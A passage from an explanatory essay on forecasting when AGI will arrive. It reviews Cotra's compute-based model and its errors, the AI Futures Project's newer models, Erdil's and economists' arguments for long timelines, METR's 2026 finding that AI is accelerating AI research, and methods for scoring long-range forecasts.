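For comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took between 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations. A task's length is how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Short tasks require between one second and about 15 minutes of experience at human speed, and long tasks require between 12 days and 32 years. Cotra considered task length the largest uncertainty in the report.

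She combined three trends to estimate how much computing developers could afford. Algorithmic improvements would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

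A simpler version with invented numbers shows how such a model produces dates. Suppose that the computing needed is somewhere between 10²⁷ and 10³⁷ operations, and that each power of ten in this range is equally likely. Developers can afford 10²⁷ operations in 2026. The affordable amount then grows by 0.6 powers of ten a year, or about fourfold, until 2032. After that, it grows by 0.2 powers of ten a year, or about 1.6-fold, because developers can no longer increase their spending so quickly. The chance that they can afford enough by a given year is the share of the range that they have covered:

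chance = (power of ten affordable − 27) / 10

By 2032, six years of fast growth have brought the affordable amount to 10³⁰·⁶, so the chance is 36%. Growth then slows. The amount reaches 10³² in 2039, which gives a 50% chance, and 10³⁶ in 2059, which gives 90%. If the fast growth had continued, the chance would have reached 50% in 2034 and 90% in 2041. The slowdown therefore delays the median by five years and the 90% date by eighteen. It creates most of the tail without any change in how hard AGI is to build.

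Cotra also allows for the possibility that the computing power needed exceeds every estimate, which makes the tail even longer. If requirements above 10³⁷ get 10% of the probability, the median moves to about 2042, and the chance doesn't reach 90% until 2064, when developers can afford everything in the original range. It then stays at 90% until they can afford more.

With Cotra's inputs, the chance of transformative AI was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and the chance didn't reach 90% until after 2100. She thought the model probably overestimated the chance by early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it underestimated the chance by later dates, because researchers would probably have found other ways to build transformative AI by then.

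### What went wrong with the 2050 date

Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040, and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The most important of her several reasons was a change in what the AI would need to do. She had pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. She also thought AI might learn to do AI research from fairly short tasks, which need less computing. And she had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

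The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the original forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). He found that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing but had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Combined with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computing power (the amount available for training, adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Alexander estimated that the gap between GPT-3 and AGI in her model was about twelve powers of ten, which would take about 22 years to cross at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

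The estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test like this one. Later work showed that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, so she had adjusted the number in the wrong direction. She had said that this was the part of the model she had studied least.

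In 2023 Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up AI research, moving the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030. The strange-looking biological anchors caused little error by comparison. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and Alexander reports that the date barely changes if the only anchor used is a brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting hours to days.

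Correcting a couple of inputs would have produced a remarkably early forecast, which could count as a success for the method, but nobody knew in 2020 which inputs to correct. A better criticism, which Alexander credits to the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, is that Cotra used single values for the growth in algorithms and the fall in prices. If she had given each a range, the final forecast would have been wider, with more probability on early dates and possibly on very late ones too.

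Cotra has since underestimated progress in another forecast. In February 2026, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her predictions of how well AI would do at software engineering already felt "much too conservative". A month earlier, she had given a 10% chance that AI would do nearly all AI research by the end of the year, according to a summary of her predictions on Planned Obsolescence.

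### What newer models extrapolate

Comparing AI with the brain was reasonable when AI systems could do little useful work, but forecasters can now extrapolate from the systems' measured abilities. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) keeps Cotra's idea of effective computing power but uses those measurements to estimate how much AGI will require.

The model's main measurement was originally METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert would need to do it. If AI systems can usually complete tasks that take an expert four hours, their time horizon is four hours. The model projects the growth of this time horizon until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It then estimates how long AI would take to match the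 best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the last stage, AI does all the research on improving AI, and the model estimates how quickly this leads to superintelligence.

Progress in the model can speed up because AI helps with the research. It can also slow down, because improvements get harder to find and growth in chips, investment and staff eventually slows. The group runs the calculation many times with different values for these factors, which produces a distribution of dates.

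The time horizon was hard to use for forecasting the first stage. Kokotajlo was unsure whether an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one month or a hundred years. His co-author Eli Lifland estimated about 125 years, as the AI Futures Project confirmed to a reader. They also had to decide whether the horizon would keep doubling at a steady pace or double faster and faster. With Kokotajlo's other settings, steady doubling delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. He thought the doublings should get faster, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. A physicist commenting on the model replied that an AI can be far better than any human and still have limits. Both can be right, because they disagree partly about what the horizon means once no human could finish the task.

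In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other guides, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at those companies. The group prefers uplift. In the simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady pace, so the wait is:

months = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled programmers' speed, that an Automated Coder would multiply it by 20, and that the doubling time was five months. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which put the Automated Coder in May 2028. The present speed-up is the weakest of these estimates. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Staff at Anthropic reported an average of four times, which is probably too high.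 Even so, the forecast only moves to spring 2029 if the present speed-up is 1.2, and to autumn 2027 if it is 4.

Revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. The group found this encouraging, but all three methods assume that recent growth will continue in some form, so they could easily be wrong together.

None of these inputs can produce a tail that lasts for decades, yet two of the three authors had one. These were their dates for the Automated Coder in August, before the group's November update and on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

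| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Even Kokotajlo's distribution is longer on the right, with ten months between his 10% and 50% dates and 29 months between his 50% and 90% dates. The AI Futures Project attributes part of this difference to the same kind of slowdown as in the invented computing-power example. If the Automated Coder has not arrived by the early 2030s, computing power and research staff will be growing more slowly by then, so each further step will take longer.

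The rest of the tail comes from doubt about the model. When the AI Futures Project published the first version in December 2025, it suggested as a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted so far. It was happy to extend the time-horizon trend for a few years but "wouldn't dream" of doing so confidently for thirty. Kokotajlo, whose median was then about 2029, still left a 6% chance that there would be no AGI by 2050. The model's 90% date for the Automated Coder, using Lifland's estimates, was 2062, but he moved it to 2085 because he was worried about a shortage of training data and about mistakes in the model that he could not yet identify. He had adjusted the group's previous model in the same way, moving its median from the end of 2028 to 2030, and was glad he had when the new model gave later dates.

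## What are the strongest arguments that AGI is still decades away?

Forecasters can leave some probability on AGI being decades away just because they doubt their own models. Others argue from specific obstacles, such as that AI revenue cannot keep growing this fast, that research needs experiments as well as ideas, that institutions change slowly, or that current methods lack something more computing power will not supply. Some of these obstacles would delay AGI itself, while others would only delay its effects.

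### Revenue growth that slows down

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, made one of the most detailed arguments that AGI is decades away in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was 2045, but he also gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten years.

To estimate when AI will do all remote work, Erdil chose to extend the trend in the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, which publishes its figures every quarter and sells to most of the industry. No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, and extending the trend in workers' share of American income would put the date a century or more away.

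Erdil then estimated the revenue that would correspond to full automation. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of those wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is a quarter of the world economy, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. He cut this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But it had grown linearly since early 2023, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil chose a projection between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

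A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that 30%. In early 2025 Nvidia's revenue was running at about $156 billion a year, seven doublings short of $20 trillion. Suppose the first doubling takes one year. If the growth rate falls by a fraction *f* with each doubling, then each doubling takes *r* = 1/(1 − *f*) times as long as the one before, and the total wait in years is:

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + *r*⁴ + *r*⁵ + *r*⁶

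| Fall in the growth rate per doubling | Years to $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50% (a straight line) | 127 |

Erdil thought that almost any slowdown would lead to a multi-decade timeline. In this version, though, a 10% fall adds only three years, so his argument depends on a large slowdown. His precedent was internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. After the dotcom boom ended, growth became about ten times slower, and their inflation-adjusted revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000.

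The AI industry has not slowed down like that so far. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. Part of this rise in the growth rate comes from Anthropic's increasing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate would climb even if neither company sped up.

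Nvidia also expects to grow faster than Erdil's path implies. In the simplified version of that path, Nvidia's growth would fall to about 62% a year during the second doubling and 40% during the third, which begins in mid-2027. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* reports that the company expects growth of about 75% in its 2028 fiscal year, which covers most of 2027. Nvidia has a commercial interest in an optimistic forecast, and one good year would not rule out a later slump.

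Revenue is also a poor guide to when AI becomes able to do the work. Companies might keep paying people for years after AI could replace them. Or, as Todd points out, competition from open-source models could push the price of AI well below its value, so AI could do all remote work without anyone earning $20 trillion from it.

### What economists look for

According to Erdil, the economist William Nordhaus thinks AGI may be more than a century away. In a 2021 paper, Nordhaus asked what economic statistics would look like if computers were about to set off runaway growth. He reasoned that machines would have to replace workers easily as they became cheaper, and that income would then move from workers to the owners of machines while productivity grew faster and faster. He tested for several such signs, found that most were missing, and concluded that runaway growth was not near.

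The test on incomes follows from a standard model of production. Let *K* be the amount of machinery, *L* the amount of labour, and *σ* the ease with which one can replace the other. Then:

owners' share of income / workers' share = constant × (*K*/*L*)^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)

If *σ* is below 1, cheaper machines raise the workers' share. If it is above 1, the owners' share rises towards 100%, but possibly very slowly. Suppose workers start with 60% of income and machinery per worker grows by 10% a year. The owners' share would then take about 137 years to reach 90% if *σ* is 1.25, and about 55 years if *σ* is 2.

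Such tests are limited because they measure how well past machines replaced past workers. An AI that could do whole jobs would raise *σ*, perhaps suddenly, without any earlier sign in the data. The tests can show that runaway growth has not begun, but they are much less informative about an AI that exists in a laboratory and has not yet spread.

A larger study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper), surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year, a little above the usual forecasts of 1.7% to 2%.

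These forecasts are modest even though the average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, matches them on cost and reliability, and shortens years of research to months or days. Economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year even in that scenario. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050.

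An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, and one growing at 3.5% doubles in 20. Karger and colleagues also cite a model of an economy with AGI that grows by more than 18% a year, which would double it in just over four years. Their experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy rather than how soon it would arrive. Their low growth forecasts are therefore not evidence that AGI is far away, because most of these economists were describing a world in which AI improves a great deal and growth changes only a little.

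People who expect AGI to change the economy slowly may be wrong, because many of them relied on historical experience, and no past technology could do most of what people do. But they still have good reasons for caution, since companies take time to adopt new tools and the slowest parts of an economy hold back the rest.

### Institutions that change slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller argument from slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and expect AI to spread as those did, through people and organisations that need time to adapt. In fields where mistakes can kill, they argue, adoption lags invention by decades.

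In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will do more to set the pace of its effects. In medicine, one of their examples, AI may well find drug candidates faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They treat this as the start of the analysis, because regulators could redesign trials and some testing could move to computer simulations.

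Slow institutions mostly delay wide use and measurable effects, the last two of the three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish, so none of this implies that AGI itself is decades away.

Barriers to adoption delay AI research least. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's approval to let its own models write code or run experiments, and it has a strong incentive to try. According to International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026), about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, on its most-used internal platform alone. If AI automates AI research before other work, slow adoption elsewhere may not delay AGI much.

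### Whether AI can speed up its own development

Erdil anticipated this reply. Many short timelines depend on a software feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, even without more chips. He doubted that this would happen, for several reasons. Real research is messy, so he thought it would be about as hard to automate as remote work in general. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so having more ideas without more computing power would soon leave them waiting for experiments. And many software improvements work only in very large models, so researchers would run out of them if computing power stopped growing.

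He called these arguments "not very strong". If they failed, he thought runaway software progress was about as likely as not. He gave a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while total computing power no more than doubled. Together these estimates imply that he gave his arguments roughly a one in five chance of failing. He expected no substantial acceleration in algorithms until AI had automated much of the economy.

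Evidence from late 2026 counts against that expectation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

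The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

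Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The report found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He also notes that, from the released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models make a single jump hard to believe.

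AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. If computing power keeps growing as before, doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to improve algorithms more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but did not see the unredacted report.) If algorithms supplied a share *s* of the old growth, they must improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast, which is three times if *s* is a half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds.

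Cotra used a range of two to three because AI may not have caused all of the speed-up. She assumed that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of labour. Progress that is two to three times as fast then needs the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour. Because good ideas get harder to find, she arrived at about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

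It is less clear that the acceleration will continue. Suppose thinking takes three-quarters of the time needed for an advance in AI research and experiments take the rest. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the whole process becomes about 3.1 times faster. Making the thinking a hundred times faster raises that only to 3.9, and the speedup can never exceed four. Cotra's square-root rule gives 3.2-fold and tenfold speedups for the same two improvements. The two models are hard to tell apart today, but they predict very different rates of progress as AI gets faster.

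In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) similarly makes a large update towards AI soon automating AI research, but only a moderate one towards a runaway acceleration afterwards. The growth of computing power had not sped up, so METR's finding rules out the strict view that progress can go no faster than its slowest-growing input. Experiments could still limit progress a little later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. He also allows that Erdil may be right that some algorithms work only at larger scales. Overall, he thinks it "still could go either way".

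Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project are more confident. They forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave this a 50% chance before 2029, and the AI Futures Project said its timelines had barely changed. By 10 November Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

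They reached 2027 or 2028 in several ways. Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027, while extending staff reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027.

These dates do not independently confirm METR's finding, since the forecasters say it was their biggest reason for the change. Even with the most aggressive settings, their August model put the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November below 4%. A surprise that big could mean the model was badly wrong, METR's estimate is too high, or some of both. They published quickly and warned that their calculations might contain errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

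### Open-ended and physical work

METR's finding mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so developers can train an AI on millions of such problems and score it automatically. A decision about which research question to pursue for the next six months is much harder to score.

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these two kinds of work. They asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. The rejections are some of the best evidence for Erdil's claim that research is messier than benchmarks suggest.

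Anthropic, by contrast, estimates that Claude now leads 26% of the company's research and development, according to International Business Times. Both findings can be true, because a company can hand over many well-defined projects while people still decide which are worth doing, and an agent that speeds up a laboratory may still be unable to write a good paper alone.

Ordinary office work falls in between. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they use for people. The best two models averaged 65%, whereas AI had failed every task in an earlier attempt by one of their colleagues. The improvement is fast, but an employer still has to pay someone to find and supply what the AI's work is missing.

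Erdil would expect the last part of the path to AGI to be the hardest. He relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things that are easy for people are hard for machines. Evolution shaped the brain for seeing, moving and dealing with unfamiliar situations, and hardly at all for arithmetic. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and, by his 2025 estimate, less than ten times faster at work such as researching a question online. As AI takes on tasks closer to what the brain does well, its speed advantage should keep shrinking.

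He used this to make a second estimate of the date. If AI needs at least as much computing as a brain to do the same work, human work should remain more important until the world's AI chips match the world's brains. He put one brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second, so eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10²⁴. Nvidia's data-centre chips managed about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, one two-thousandth as many. With chips improving at their recent rate and spending of $10 trillion a year, AI chips would be well past the brains' total in twenty years.

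But replacing remote workers would take less than matching every brain on Earth. If a tenth of humanity did remote work for a quarter of the hours in a week, the target would be only 50 times the 2024 total, which would remove more than five of the eleven doublings needed.

Moravec's paradox is most convincing for physical work. METR measured how fast AI improves at well-specified tasks and AI research, but progress in either area doesn't show that a robot can rewire an old house. Physical work therefore remains a good reason to expect full automation of labour to arrive late. It is a weaker reason to expect AGI to arrive late, because AGI needs no physical skill.

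### A missing insight

A different argument is that current methods will never reach AGI, however much computing power they use. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of this view. He has argued that language models learn too little about how the physical world works, lack lasting memory and plan badly. He wants researchers to build systems that learn an internal model of the world, largely from video.

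AI's mathematical results in 2026 refute the simplest form of this argument, that language models can only recombine what people have already written. If that were true, OpenAI's AI could not have solved a Millennium Prize problem. The results don't refute a more careful version, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. An AI can try thousands of approaches and learn from a proof checker which steps are valid, while someone running a hospital or founding a company gets a few ambiguous results a year. Erdil noted in 2025 that AI models still needed more examples than people do to learn the same thing, and solving famous problems does not show that this has changed.

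Even if an insight is missing, finding it may not take decades. In 2024 LeCun himself expected his alternative to take years, perhaps a decade. Even if the chance of finding the insight were only 2% a year, which implies a median wait of 34 years, AI that made the search ten times faster would cut that wait to about three and a half years. AI may help much less than that, because finding a new way to think about intelligence is open-ended research, which Kapoor and colleagues' reviewers found that AI agents did badly. Needing several insights in a row would also lengthen the wait.

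### What a long forecast now depends on

Events in 2026 most weakened Erdil's claim that AI would not greatly speed up its own development until it had transformed the economy. Revenue has also grown faster than he expected, though a slump could still prove him right. Those events weakened the economists' and institutional arguments less, because these were mainly about what happens after AI becomes capable.

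Anyone who expects AGI in 2046 or later now has to believe that open-ended cognitive work will stay beyond AI for twenty years, even though AI is already speeding up the research aimed at it. An early limit on experiments, a missing insight or a deliberate slowdown could make that true. A long wait is still a reasonable possibility, particularly since the strongest evidence against it comes from one company and is mostly secret. But AI's failure to transform the economy so far is not enough on its own to support that view. The case for a long wait will be considerably stronger if AI agents are still failing expert review in 2028 and progress has levelled off.

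## How can a forecast about the distant future be judged today?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2075 until 2075, and by then the decisions that depended on it will have been made long before. Until then, people can check how the same forecasters did on nearer questions, how older long-range forecasts turned out, and whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent with each other. They can also ask what the forecaster would accept as evidence of being wrong.

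### Scores on nearer questions

In October 2026 Todd compared the previous 18 months of AI progress with forecasts that he and others had made. He had made some of his own as a member of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
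| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
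| Large effects on GDP and jobs | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competition programming. The time horizon is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time. It grew so quickly that one forecast nearly came true during the survey that collected it. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

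Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Even *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extremely aggressive, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events had moved 70–90% as fast as in that scenario.

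Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment, but most of them predicted this, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them. Todd may have been too optimistic in expecting the leading companies' revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

The misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than their number suggests. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and one wrong judgement like this can make forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue too low at the same time.

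Another group did better on some of the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people who had predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test and seven too high on a software engineering test. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

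Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Those who gave later dates scored slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. A year of good forecasts therefore gave no reason to trust one group over the other about AGI.

Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores imply for AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose timelines differ largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AGI is. A contest to predict benchmark scores can't settle that disagreement. Forecasts of how much AI speeds up research would be a better test, because the two expect different results.

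### The miss on mathematics

AI researchers made a much larger error about mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, they thought AI would need 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The median forecast in the December 2024 survey was about 2054. AI solved such a problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

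The LEAP experts did better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that their median forecast in 2025 was a 60% chance by 2040, though their question also counted AI that substantially helped a human solver. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave at most 30%, according to Sarma and colleagues.

Correcting the researchers' other dates by the same amount doesn't work. Taking 28 years off their 2047 date for machines that do every task better than people would give 2019, which is wrong. The 2023 researchers also had the order wrong. They expected a machine to be able to wire a new house by about 2040, ten years before AI solved a famous mathematical problem, and they expected the mathematics slightly later than machines that could do everything. Their poor judgment of which tasks are hard for AI is a reason to widen a timeline in both directions, as well as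 to move it earlier.

How much earlier a forecast should move depends on why the forecaster expected AGI to be late. Todd had suspected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Anyone whose long timeline relied mainly on that gap has lost their best reason for it, while someone who relied on the difficulty of physical or open-ended work has lost much less support for theirs. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) takes a view of this second kind in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, arguing that human intelligence also involves judgement, imagination and embodied experience, which standard measures fail to capture.

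Klainerman may be right that mathematics is a special case, but people who always thought so should have expected AI to succeed there early. Suppose one school of thought had given a 5% chance to a Millennium Prize Problem being solved by the end of 2026, and another had given it 1%. The solution would have surprised both, but someone who had trusted them equally should now trust the first five times as much on this subject. If both had said 1%, the result would be a reason to trust both less, but not to prefer either.

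Researchers have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey with what had happened by 2023 and judged the experts' forecasts "just right". But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that in 2022 researchers expected AI to start writing simple Python code in about 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Adjusting new forecasts to correct for the errors of the last few years might therefore not make them more accurate.

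### Forecasts that have already come due

Another approach is to check how forecasts from decades ago turned out. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes that most arguments about the accuracy of such forecasts are anecdotal. Optimists list old predictions that now look clever, and pessimists list ones that look foolish. A proper experiment would take at least ten years to produce a result.

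Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. The predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Fifteen had already failed, and in those the predicted wait for human-level AI was similar to that in the rest.

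Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those placed AI's arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as recording whether the predictor was an expert. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by profession, 54% of those from AGI researchers gave dates 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those from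 other AI researchers. The groups did differ, but nobody can say which was more accurate because most of the predicted dates haven't arrived.

People often joke that AI has been twenty years away since the 1950s. Repeating that forecast every year can be consistent, since a constant 3.4% yearly chance of AGI always leaves the median arrival date twenty years away. But at that rate, the chance of going seventy years without AGI, as we have, is only about 9%. The true rate was therefore probably lower for most of that time, although it may be higher now.

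Armstrong and Sotala had a good explanation for why these predictions are so poor. Experts become accurate when they quickly learn whether they were right, but people who predict AGI don't find out for decades, if ever. They also argued that people are fairly good at predicting how long steady work will take but not when someone will have an insight. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. Anyone who thinks AGI needs a missing insight should therefore give a very wide range of dates, rather than a confident date late in the century.

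The best evidence that long-range forecasts can work comes from politics. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered forty questions about whether countries would break up or change their borders. They spent roughly a minute on each country.

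The researchers used the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and what happened:

(*f* − *x*)²

Here *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, specialists forecast more accurately than other participants, with an average score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). They also beat a simple rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. When specialists thought a country was more likely than not to go nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others. On borders, specialists had no advantage, averaging 0.097 against 0.092, and errors grew two and a half times as fast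 as they did for nuclear weapons when forecasts looked further ahead.

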